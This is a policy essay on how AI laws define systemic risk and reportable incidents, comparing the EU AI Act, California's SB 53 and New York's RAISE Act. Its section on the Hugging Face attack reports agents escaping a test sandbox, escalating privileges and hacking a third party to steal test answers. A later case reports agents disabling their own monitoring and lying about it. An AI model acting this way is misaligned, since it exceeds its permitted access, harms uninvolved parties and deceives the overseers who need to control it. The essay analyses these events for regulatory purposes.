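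The words "specific to" cause most of the difficulty. If they mean that only the most advanced models pose that type of risk, hardly anything qualifies, since older models also produce biased text and disinformation. A looser reading, which requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, would cover almost everything, including ordinary text generation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this looser reading, but they think the Act and the AI Office's guidelines point to something in between, where a risk counts if its level (probability combined with severity) is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

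On this reading, a serious harm can fall outside the definition because older models are just as bad. Suppose a new chatbot and a much older one both wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants from a minority group. If the harm is otherwise the same, the discrimination isn't a systemic risk, however many people are denied jobs.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts, although the research they review on model size and bias is mixed. Training on human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, while implicit bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. They therefore also argue that the same bias does more damage in the most advanced models, because companies put these models to more uses and people trust them more. They say this discrimination affects the market by matching workers badly to jobs and keeping protected groups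 from getting credit.

The argument from scale is the weak point, because the number of people who use a model depends on price, marketing and habit as well as capability. An older model with more users could do more damage than a newer one. Hacker and colleagues are also less willing to apply the argument to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They see at best a "narrow road" to counting these, because error rates fall as models improve, but wide use and misplaced trust would magnify hallucinations too. A developer's lawyer could use these weaknesses to contest the argument, so a legislature that wants discrimination covered should name it.

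They also criticise the link to the "most advanced" models because an older model can lose its classification as new ones come out, although its risks and its users haven't changed. They propose that the Act define systemic risk by the harm alone, and state separately which models have duties.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already works more like this. Article 34(1) lists four groups of systemic risk:

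- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

The second group explicitly includes non-discrimination. Nobody has to show that a risk is specific to the newest services or that it affects the market. These duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would cover a social network whose algorithm shows engineering jobs mostly to men, but not an employer that ranks applicants with its own software.

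### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers can show they comply with the AI Act's model rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up in 2025. Hacker and colleagues describe its Safety and Security chapter as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted to give equal attention to fundamental rights.

The chapter requires every developer that signs it to address four specified systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't among them, but Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and an appendix mentions discrimination as something to consider.

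A signatory has to ask whether its model poses a systemic risk of discrimination, but it may decide that the answer is no. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies and the AI Office will give this assessment much attention. California's SB 53 does not require even that, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover discrimination.

### The case for keeping thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute doesn't measure harm. Casper and colleagues argue that until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI systems well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers can estimate compute before training starts, that methods for measuring it are fairly well established, and that outsiders who operate or monitor data centres may be able to check the figure. The number of people a model affects becomes known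 only after release, which is too late for a duty that applies during training.

They also list the defects of training compute as a measure. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, companies now use more of their compute to run models than they used to, and a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs. Training compute also doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. They conclude that lawmakers should use it, if at all, as an initial filter to pick out companies for closer scrutiny, and never on its own.

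A filter works if the things it removes are mostly safe. That is plausible for attacks that need the most capable models, though Puri's results make it less plausible for fraud. It is false for hiring software, where the filter would remove the logistic regression before anyone applied the closer scrutiny that might have found the bias.

Thresholds also spare small firms. Raman and colleagues are concerned about these firms too, because badly scoped fairness rules can favour large companies that find compliance easier. A compute threshold exempts any firm that can't afford a huge training run. A revenue threshold is less precise. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic company-size thresholds, noting that some leading AI companies have few employees and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built influential models while relatively small. Such thresholds could also cover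 large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. California adopted its revenue threshold three months later. Combining it with a compute threshold excludes firms that are only trying out AI, but a young company with a very capable model and little income still avoids the further duties.

Small firms can cause present harms on a large scale. A vendor with ten employees could sell a screening tool that rejects a million applicants a year. A legislature can give such a firm lighter duties, but exempting it altogether leaves those applicants protected only by general law.

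The best reply to the critics is that legislators can put a compute threshold in one rule and a use-based test in another, as the EU did in its AI Act. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to fit each law's purpose and say that no single metric suits every AI system, which also favours separate tests for separate aims. Compute thresholds therefore hinder efforts to reduce present harms mainly when legislators pass the compute-based rule and then postpone or weaken the use-based one, as has happened in Europe.

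### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103–306) and 81 above 10^26 (45–148). The forecast is based on estimates of how fast the world's AI computing will grow, how much of it will go into training models for release, and how that will be divided between large and small models.

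The forecast was fairly accurate in its first months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, identified 33 models above 10^25, the newest from about the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's median was 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is about what they forecast for that point. Epoch estimated that two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26, compared with a median forecast of seven by the end of 2025. A separate Epoch projection puts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, slightly more than Kumar and Manning's median of 24.

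These counts are uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. Where Epoch infers it from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25, so the true number could easily be below the EU's threshold. Epoch also couldn't rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold. Its list includes video generators, which may not count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning also note that the EU wouldn't regulate models that companies offer only elsewhere.

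A regulator with a small staff may struggle to supervise 165 models. The law could instead cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, so that the threshold moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect this to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This threshold would suit a law about dangerous new capabilities. For present harms, it has the drawback Hacker and colleagues identified, that a model could drop out of the law while employers were still using it to screen applicants. A fixed threshold would keep such models covered, but neither threshold would cover the logistic regression.

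### Two hiring tools under the three tests

Suppose one employer buys a logistic regression model for screening applicants from a vendor with $8 million in annual revenue. Another pays for a chatbot that a company with $10 billion in revenue trained using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and tells it to rank CVs. Both tools mark down applicants with career breaks.

| Test | Small classifier | Frontier chatbot |
|---|---|---|
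| Training compute (10^25 or 10^26) | Covers no one | Covers the developer, but not the employer |
| Revenue over $500 million, as in SB 53 | Covers no one | Gives the developer further duties; the employer's revenue is irrelevant |
| EU high-risk uses | Covers vendor and employer, if the software counts as an AI system | Covers the employer |
| Colorado's consequential decisions | Applies if the score materially influences the decision | Applies if the ranking materially influences the decision |

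The compute and revenue tests do little for rejected applicants in either case. They cover the chatbot's developer, but in California the developer's duties concern catastrophic risk, and in the EU it may decide that hiring bias isn't a systemic risk. The employer chose to rank people with a chatbot and could stop at any time, but it has no duties under these tests. The use-based laws treat the two groups of applicants alike, as they should, since both lost a chance at a job for the same reason. In the EU, an employer that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may also take on a provider's duties, as Raman and colleagues point out.

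Use-based tests are weak when they rely on the employer's own account of how it uses a tool. An employer can say that a recruiter makes every decision and that the ranking is only background. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, exempted tools with human oversight, although Raman and colleagues cite studies showing that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from New York's experience that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Colorado's phrase "materially influence" leaves room for the same dispute, so regulators need a way to check employers' claims, for example by comparing the tool's rankings with the people the employer interviewed.

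Now suppose someone uses the same chatbot for help making a pathogen. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk list don't apply, because no one is making a decision about hiring, lending or benefits. Only the compute test gives the developer relevant duties. A statute meant to cover all three cases therefore needs both tests, so that it applies to any model above the compute threshold and to any system, of any size, used for a listed decision. Each test also needs its own duties, because a plan for preventing biological attacks would be pointless for the classifier's vendor, and testing job applications for bias wouldn't stop someone from making a pathogen.

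## Defining the incidents that must be reported

Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell an authority about certain events, and the definition of those events determines what companies must report. The laws in force differ mainly on whether someone must already have suffered damage and whether a breach of a person's rights counts as damage.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

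SB 53 calls the event a "critical safety incident". Some commentaries quote an earlier version of the bill, so it is worth going through the enacted text, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces. It lists four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or changes or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
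- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only deception of the developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt. Stolen weights and loss of control become reportable once at least one person is injured. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have nothing to report. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

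The confusion about property arises because the Act defines these incidents twice. In the chapter on whistleblowers, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, and the model need not be a frontier model. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects. In the reporting chapter, a theft counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If criminals used stolen weights to empty thousands of bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft unless the losses exceeded $1 billion.

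The reporting definition excludes harm that builds up slowly, however large it becomes. Suppose welfare software wrongly reclaims $1,200 from each of 900,000 people over several years. The total is $1.08 billion, which exceeds the statutory threshold, but no single incident caused it. Miscalculating a debt is also not one of the listed ways a catastrophe can occur.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition, so a dangerous near miss that falls outside it still need not be reported. Every frontier developer must report, but the Act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only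 to those above the $500 million revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents in identical terms, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's law shortens the deadline to 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which makes developers report sooner but doesn't require them to report more incidents. The law also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department could use that power to clarify what "loss of control" means, but a regulation can't ordinarily remove an injury requirement that the legislature wrote into the statute.

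### Serious incidents in the EU and the OECD's wider definition

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
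- serious harm to property or the environment

Discrimination can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody suffers physical injury. The European Commission's 2021 proposal left out fundamental rights but covered events that "might have led" to harm. The final Act added fundamental rights and dropped these near misses. On paper, Europe's definition is much better suited to present harms than California's, but it is worse at catching early signs of a disaster.

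Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. They must report once they have established that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that spreads across several member states. Deployers that identify a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority. In practice, these duties will not apply until the delayed high-risk rules take effect.

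Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights.

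In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a non-binding definition of an AI incident. It covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or harm to property, communities or the environment. Breaches of labour and intellectual property law also count. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, a separate category that includes near misses.

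| What counts | California and New York | EU AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Only through misuse of stolen or altered weights, or loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Breach of fundamental rights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss | Only deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | No | Yes, as a hazard |
| Many small harms over time | No | Yes, if they include serious harm or a breach of rights | Yes, as a series of events |
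| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days | None |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages from public repositories. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the test answers, and broke into it, partly by using stolen credentials.

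*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the attack to 11 July and calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (copies of the models that act on their own), according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and shut down the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

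OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It made its role public on 21 July. A model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an "internal-only research model prototype" did most of the damage. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and had Redwood Research and the independent evaluator METR assess the agents' behaviour.

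This was a loss of control, the danger AI safety researchers had warned about, and it caused a present harm. A company that had no part in the test had to repel an intruder. When KQED reported on it, it was still unclear whether the intruder had taken customers' or partners' data.

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so only deception of the developer could have made the attack reportable in California. Arnold and Llerena check that part of the definition condition by condition:

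1. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide it.
2. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, but not an attack on a real company. The exclusion for evaluations therefore arguably did not apply.
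3. It is hard to argue that an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

According to KQED's article, SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The statute's wording is narrower, excluding only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. A test of hacking skill does not obviously fit that description. The main obstacle is the condition on catastrophic risk, which requires a developer to decide how alarming an event is before it has to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because an authority collects reports to find out how alarming events are.

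State officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because the Act keeps reports out of the public record. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include Cal OES. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack ten days after it happened, before a report under SB 53 would have been due.

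A later case fits the definition better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. One of them falsely denied what it had done, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). This is close to the deception SB 53 describes, and it did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. But OpenAI could argue that the incident does not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, particularly since it thinks the behaviour might be "benign" persistence.

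### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it became the first major laboratory to ask for changes to the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. It defines these incidents as behaviour that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's private data.

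The word "could" is the most useful part of the proposal because it would require companies to report near misses. The emphasis on unreleased models is a smaller change than it looks, since SB 53's reporting duty isn't limited to released models and a report must already state whether the incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported because of the requirement of injury or catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's wording would remove for attacks on outsiders.

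But the wording would leave out attacks on the developer itself. The attorney general's complaint describes a swarm of experimental agents that obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. For anyone worried about loss of control, such an attack is at least as serious as a break-in elsewhere. The proposal would also add nothing for the rejected job applicant or the person with a false welfare debt.

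### California's lawsuit

On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

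The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice. Some of the allegations also resemble conduct that SB 53 penalises. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework and may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which may or may not be part of that framework.

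Separately, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That allegation concerns the Act's publication duties and does not affect whether the company had to report the attack.

OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's own precautions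 were inadequate, which the state will have to prove.

The course of the investigation suggests that a special reporting duty is needed even though the attorney general could act under general law without one. Bonta's office opened the investigation only in September, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure left out many incidents.

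The state still complains of obstruction, alleging that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A duty to report loss of control even when no one is injured would have given officials at least a list of the events and their dates before any dispute over subpoenas began.

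### Five events under two definitions

The June breach in Australia complements the Hugging Face case because the victim was a public service. An OpenAI agent broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

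The table compares these two cases with three ordinary present harms. The EU column shows how each event would be treated if it had happened in the EU and the high-risk rules already applied.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | No: discrimination is not a listed harm | Yes, as a breach of equality law, if the software counts as an AI system |
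| A chatbot contributes to a user's suicide | Probably not: one death counts only through misuse of weights or loss of control | Yes, if it runs on a systemic-risk model; otherwise usually not |
| Software issues wrongful welfare debts | No: neither the harm nor, usually, the model qualifies | Probably, if the software counts as an AI system and the error breaches a protected right |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Arguable: it depends on the harm and on which model caused it |
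| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | Probably not: no reported injury | Arguable: exposure of personal data could be a breach of rights |

The chatbot case is the hardest to fit under California's SB 53. The Act counts a single death caused by loss of control of a model, but it doesn't define "loss of control," and a chatbot that harms a user while conversing as its makers intended isn't obviously out of control. A family's lawyer could argue that a model which encourages self-harm against its instructions has escaped its developer's control, but a company would have little reason to interpret its reporting duty that way. California covers such chatbots in a separate statute, SB 243, which will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports will give officials some indication of how often users are in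 danger, but won't notify them of particular deaths.

In Europe, a chatbot isn't a high-risk use merely because vulnerable people confide in it. If it runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider must report any death that the model directly or indirectly led to, but providers of smaller models usually have no such duty. A bereaved family's position therefore depends on a choice of model supplier that the user knew nothing about.

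It is unclear whether EU law covers the two cyberattacks, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI's prototype was not for sale, which helps the company, but the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the unreleased prototype. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator could argue that agents on the open internet were operating in those conditions, whatever the researchers had planned. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among the cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report within five days, so the company would have had some difficulty treating the matter as purely internal.

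The definition covers the hiring tool and the welfare software, but the provider's duty to report depends on someone connecting the harm to the software, and the provider may never see whom the employer interviewed. A law could fix this with a numerical trigger. American employment regulators have long used a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the tool selects 60 men (30%) and 36 women (18%), the ratio is 0.6, and under such a trigger the employer would have to report.

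Such a trigger would produce false alarms, especially when there are few applicants, and a tool that passes could still discriminate against people with career breaks or disabilities. It still seems adequate as a reason to file a short report. For welfare software, the equivalent might be the share of disputed debts that an appeal body cancels, which the agency already knows.

### Who receives reports, and what they can do

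Developers and members of the public can submit SB 53 reports to Cal OES through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the event involved internal use. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

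The Californian Act exempts these reports from public-records requests. Cal OES or the attorney general "may" pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The Act doesn't list victims of an attack or foreign governments as recipients. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor would see the reports, possibly with trade secrets redacted, but the Act doesn't guarantee this.

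So even if SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had reported it on time, the Act would not have ensured that anyone told the Australian government. A drafter who wants reports to help the people affected should require the developer to notify them directly. California already requires a company hit by an ordinary data breach to tell the people whose data it lost.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* also requires Cal OES to send the Legislature an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information from 1 January 2027. The report can include only what Cal OES has reviewed, and if it covers very few events, it may have to be vague to protect the companies involved. The first report could be nearly empty, and officials should not take that as evidence of safety.

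The Californian system is weakest after a report has been made. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of a report are unclear. The Act gives Cal OES no express power to demand more information, inspect a model or stop a test. The attorney general can sue for penalties if a large developer fails to report, but a developer that reports promptly and changes nothing has met its reporting duty.

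European authorities have broader powers. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, and it must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights. These measures don't restore an applicant's lost job or repay a wrongful debt, for which the person would need a court or an agency with power to reopen the decision.

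Broader definitions would be of limited use without officials able to handle the resulting reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the sorting of incident information as one of California's main early design choices, and they say the state must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The Act requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident", which the Legislature would have to revisit on its own initiative.

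### What other industries do about near misses

Older reporting systems suggest that a law can require reports of near misses without requiring reports of every incident. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. A similar clause in SB 53 could cover any loss of control that would be likely to cause injury if it recurred with a more capable model. This standard would be much easier to meet than "materially increased catastrophic risk", because it concerns a repeat of the same event rather than the overall danger of disaster.

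A wide definition can bring in a great many reports. The Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million device reports a year, far more than a small AI office could read. Arnold and Llerena answer that a short report takes little effort, so the definition of a reportable incident can be wide, and lawmakers can keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. For most such events they would accept periodic reports, or a brief notice first and a full account once the company has dealt with the emergency. They also want officials to have investigative powers, since nobody can list every useful question in advance.

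To reduce the fear of punishment, the United States lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report aviation safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

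California has mixed these functions. Cal OES receives the reports, but it may share them with other state agencies, and the attorney general enforces the Act. A company that expects a report to become evidence will write as little as it can. OpenAI disclosed the attack, published a long technical account and ended up in court, which may have taught other laboratories to say less. But immunity would be a bad solution where a company has injured people or ignored warnings, and for present harms it could deprive victims of evidence they need. A sensible compromise would bar the use of near-miss reports in penalty proceedings but leave people who suffer harm free to sue.

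*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Its framework treats the type of incident and how far the harm has materialised as separate choices, whereas SB 53 ties them together. A drafter who separates them can require reports of near misses in loss of control and hacking, where waiting for damage is dangerous, but only of actual breaches in hiring or welfare, where nearly every system makes some mistakes and reports of near misses would overwhelm the rest.

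### What voluntary databases record and miss

Several public databases collect AI incidents, though no law requires anyone to report to them. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and editors link each incident to published reports, mostly news articles. Its definition covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, so a false arrest and a chatbot's dangerous advice can both appear. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents and hazards automatically from news coverage.

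These collections cover more than any statute does, and anyone can use them. Researchers can look for earlier failures of the same kind, and legislators can check which known harms a draft definition would leave out. But the collections include a harm only if someone has noticed it and it has been published. Hugging Face's announcement would have reached them in July, while the Medicare breach could not have appeared until somebody made it public. Most of the dozens of losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general would have been missing.

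Discrimination is under-represented for a similar reason. A journalist can write about a man whom police arrested because of facial recognition, but a hiring tool that quietly lowers thousands of scores produces no single event to report. Counts also rise when newspapers cover AI more, so a doubling of entries doesn't mean harm has doubled.

Voluntary reporting can miss most cases of harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of systems that rely on doctors and others to report voluntarily, and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors at least know which drug a patient took, but a person refused a loan or a benefit may not know that software was involved, and so may have nothing to report unless the law requires the deployer to tell them.

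## Writing transparency duties for developers and for deployers

Transparency duties apply before anything has gone wrong, whereas incident reports reach the authorities afterwards and may never become public. These duties require companies, for example, to publish how they test a model or to tell a person that software is helping to decide their case. The frontier laws place transparency duties on developers and limit most of them to catastrophic risk. Duties that would show who uses AI, and on whom, fall mainly on deployers and come from other laws.

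### What frontier developers must publish

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer can include this report in its system card, a document of test results that many laboratories already publish with new models.

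The table goes through the required contents, as AGORA reproduces them, and marks which could help to expose a present harm.

| Required content | Who publishes it | Could it expose a present harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework: capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments, review before release, risks from internal use | Large developers | No, these items concern catastrophic risk |
| Framework: security of unreleased weights, response to critical safety incidents, internal governance | Large developers | Hardly ever |
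| Framework: use of national and international standards | Large developers | Slightly, since some standards deal with bias, but the framework itself is about catastrophic risk |
| Report: website, release date, types of output | All frontier developers | Barely, though the date can help to link a complaint to a version |
| Report: supported languages | All frontier developers | Yes, if an agency uses the model in a language that isn't listed |
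| Report: intended uses and general restrictions | All frontier developers | Yes, if a deployer has gone beyond them |
| Report: a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | Yes, if the injured person knows which model was involved |
| Report: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | No |

If a county uses a model to answer benefit claims in Haitian Creole, and the model's report doesn't list that language, a claimant's lawyer could cite the report to argue that the county should have known not to use the model for those claims.

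But developers can satisfy the useful items by doing very little. They can describe the intended use as general assistance, and they need not answer or count the messages they receive. The item on restrictions also changes little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that all 13 companies it examined already published permitted and prohibited uses before SB 53 took effect.

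Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

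The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same framework contents as California's law but is stricter in several ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each item in the framework, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach it. The state's new AI office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but injured people cannot sue under the Act.

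Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. That is a good reason for disclosure, but the Act will generate evidence mostly about the risks it names, so a legislature that relied on it in 2028 might know a good deal about pathogens and almost nothing about AI in hiring.

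### Why harm in deployment stays out of sight

A developer can measure how its model performs on a test, but the harm often depends on how someone else uses the output. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech-recognition software that makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The developer can publish the error rate, but the harm occurs when a court accepts a faulty transcript as its official record, and the developer's disclosures would not cover that use.

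The deployer's decision rule can matter as much as the model. Suppose a model scores job applicants out of 100. Men's scores average 60 and women's 57, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. An employer with many vacancies interviews everyone who scores above 50, which is 84% of the men and 76% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule of thumb. An employer with few vacancies interviews only those who score above 75, which is 6.7% of the men and 3.6% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.54, below the four-fifths threshold.

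Both employers used the same model with the same three-point gap. The developer could publish the gap but neither ratio, because it doesn't know where each employer set the cut-off. Each employer also supplies its own job description, applicants and instructions, often through a vendor that built the hiring product. Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell models mainly to businesses, say they lack information from deployers about how much customers use the models and for what.

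The people affected seldom know enough to fill the gap, and a regulator that receives no complaints has little reason to investigate.

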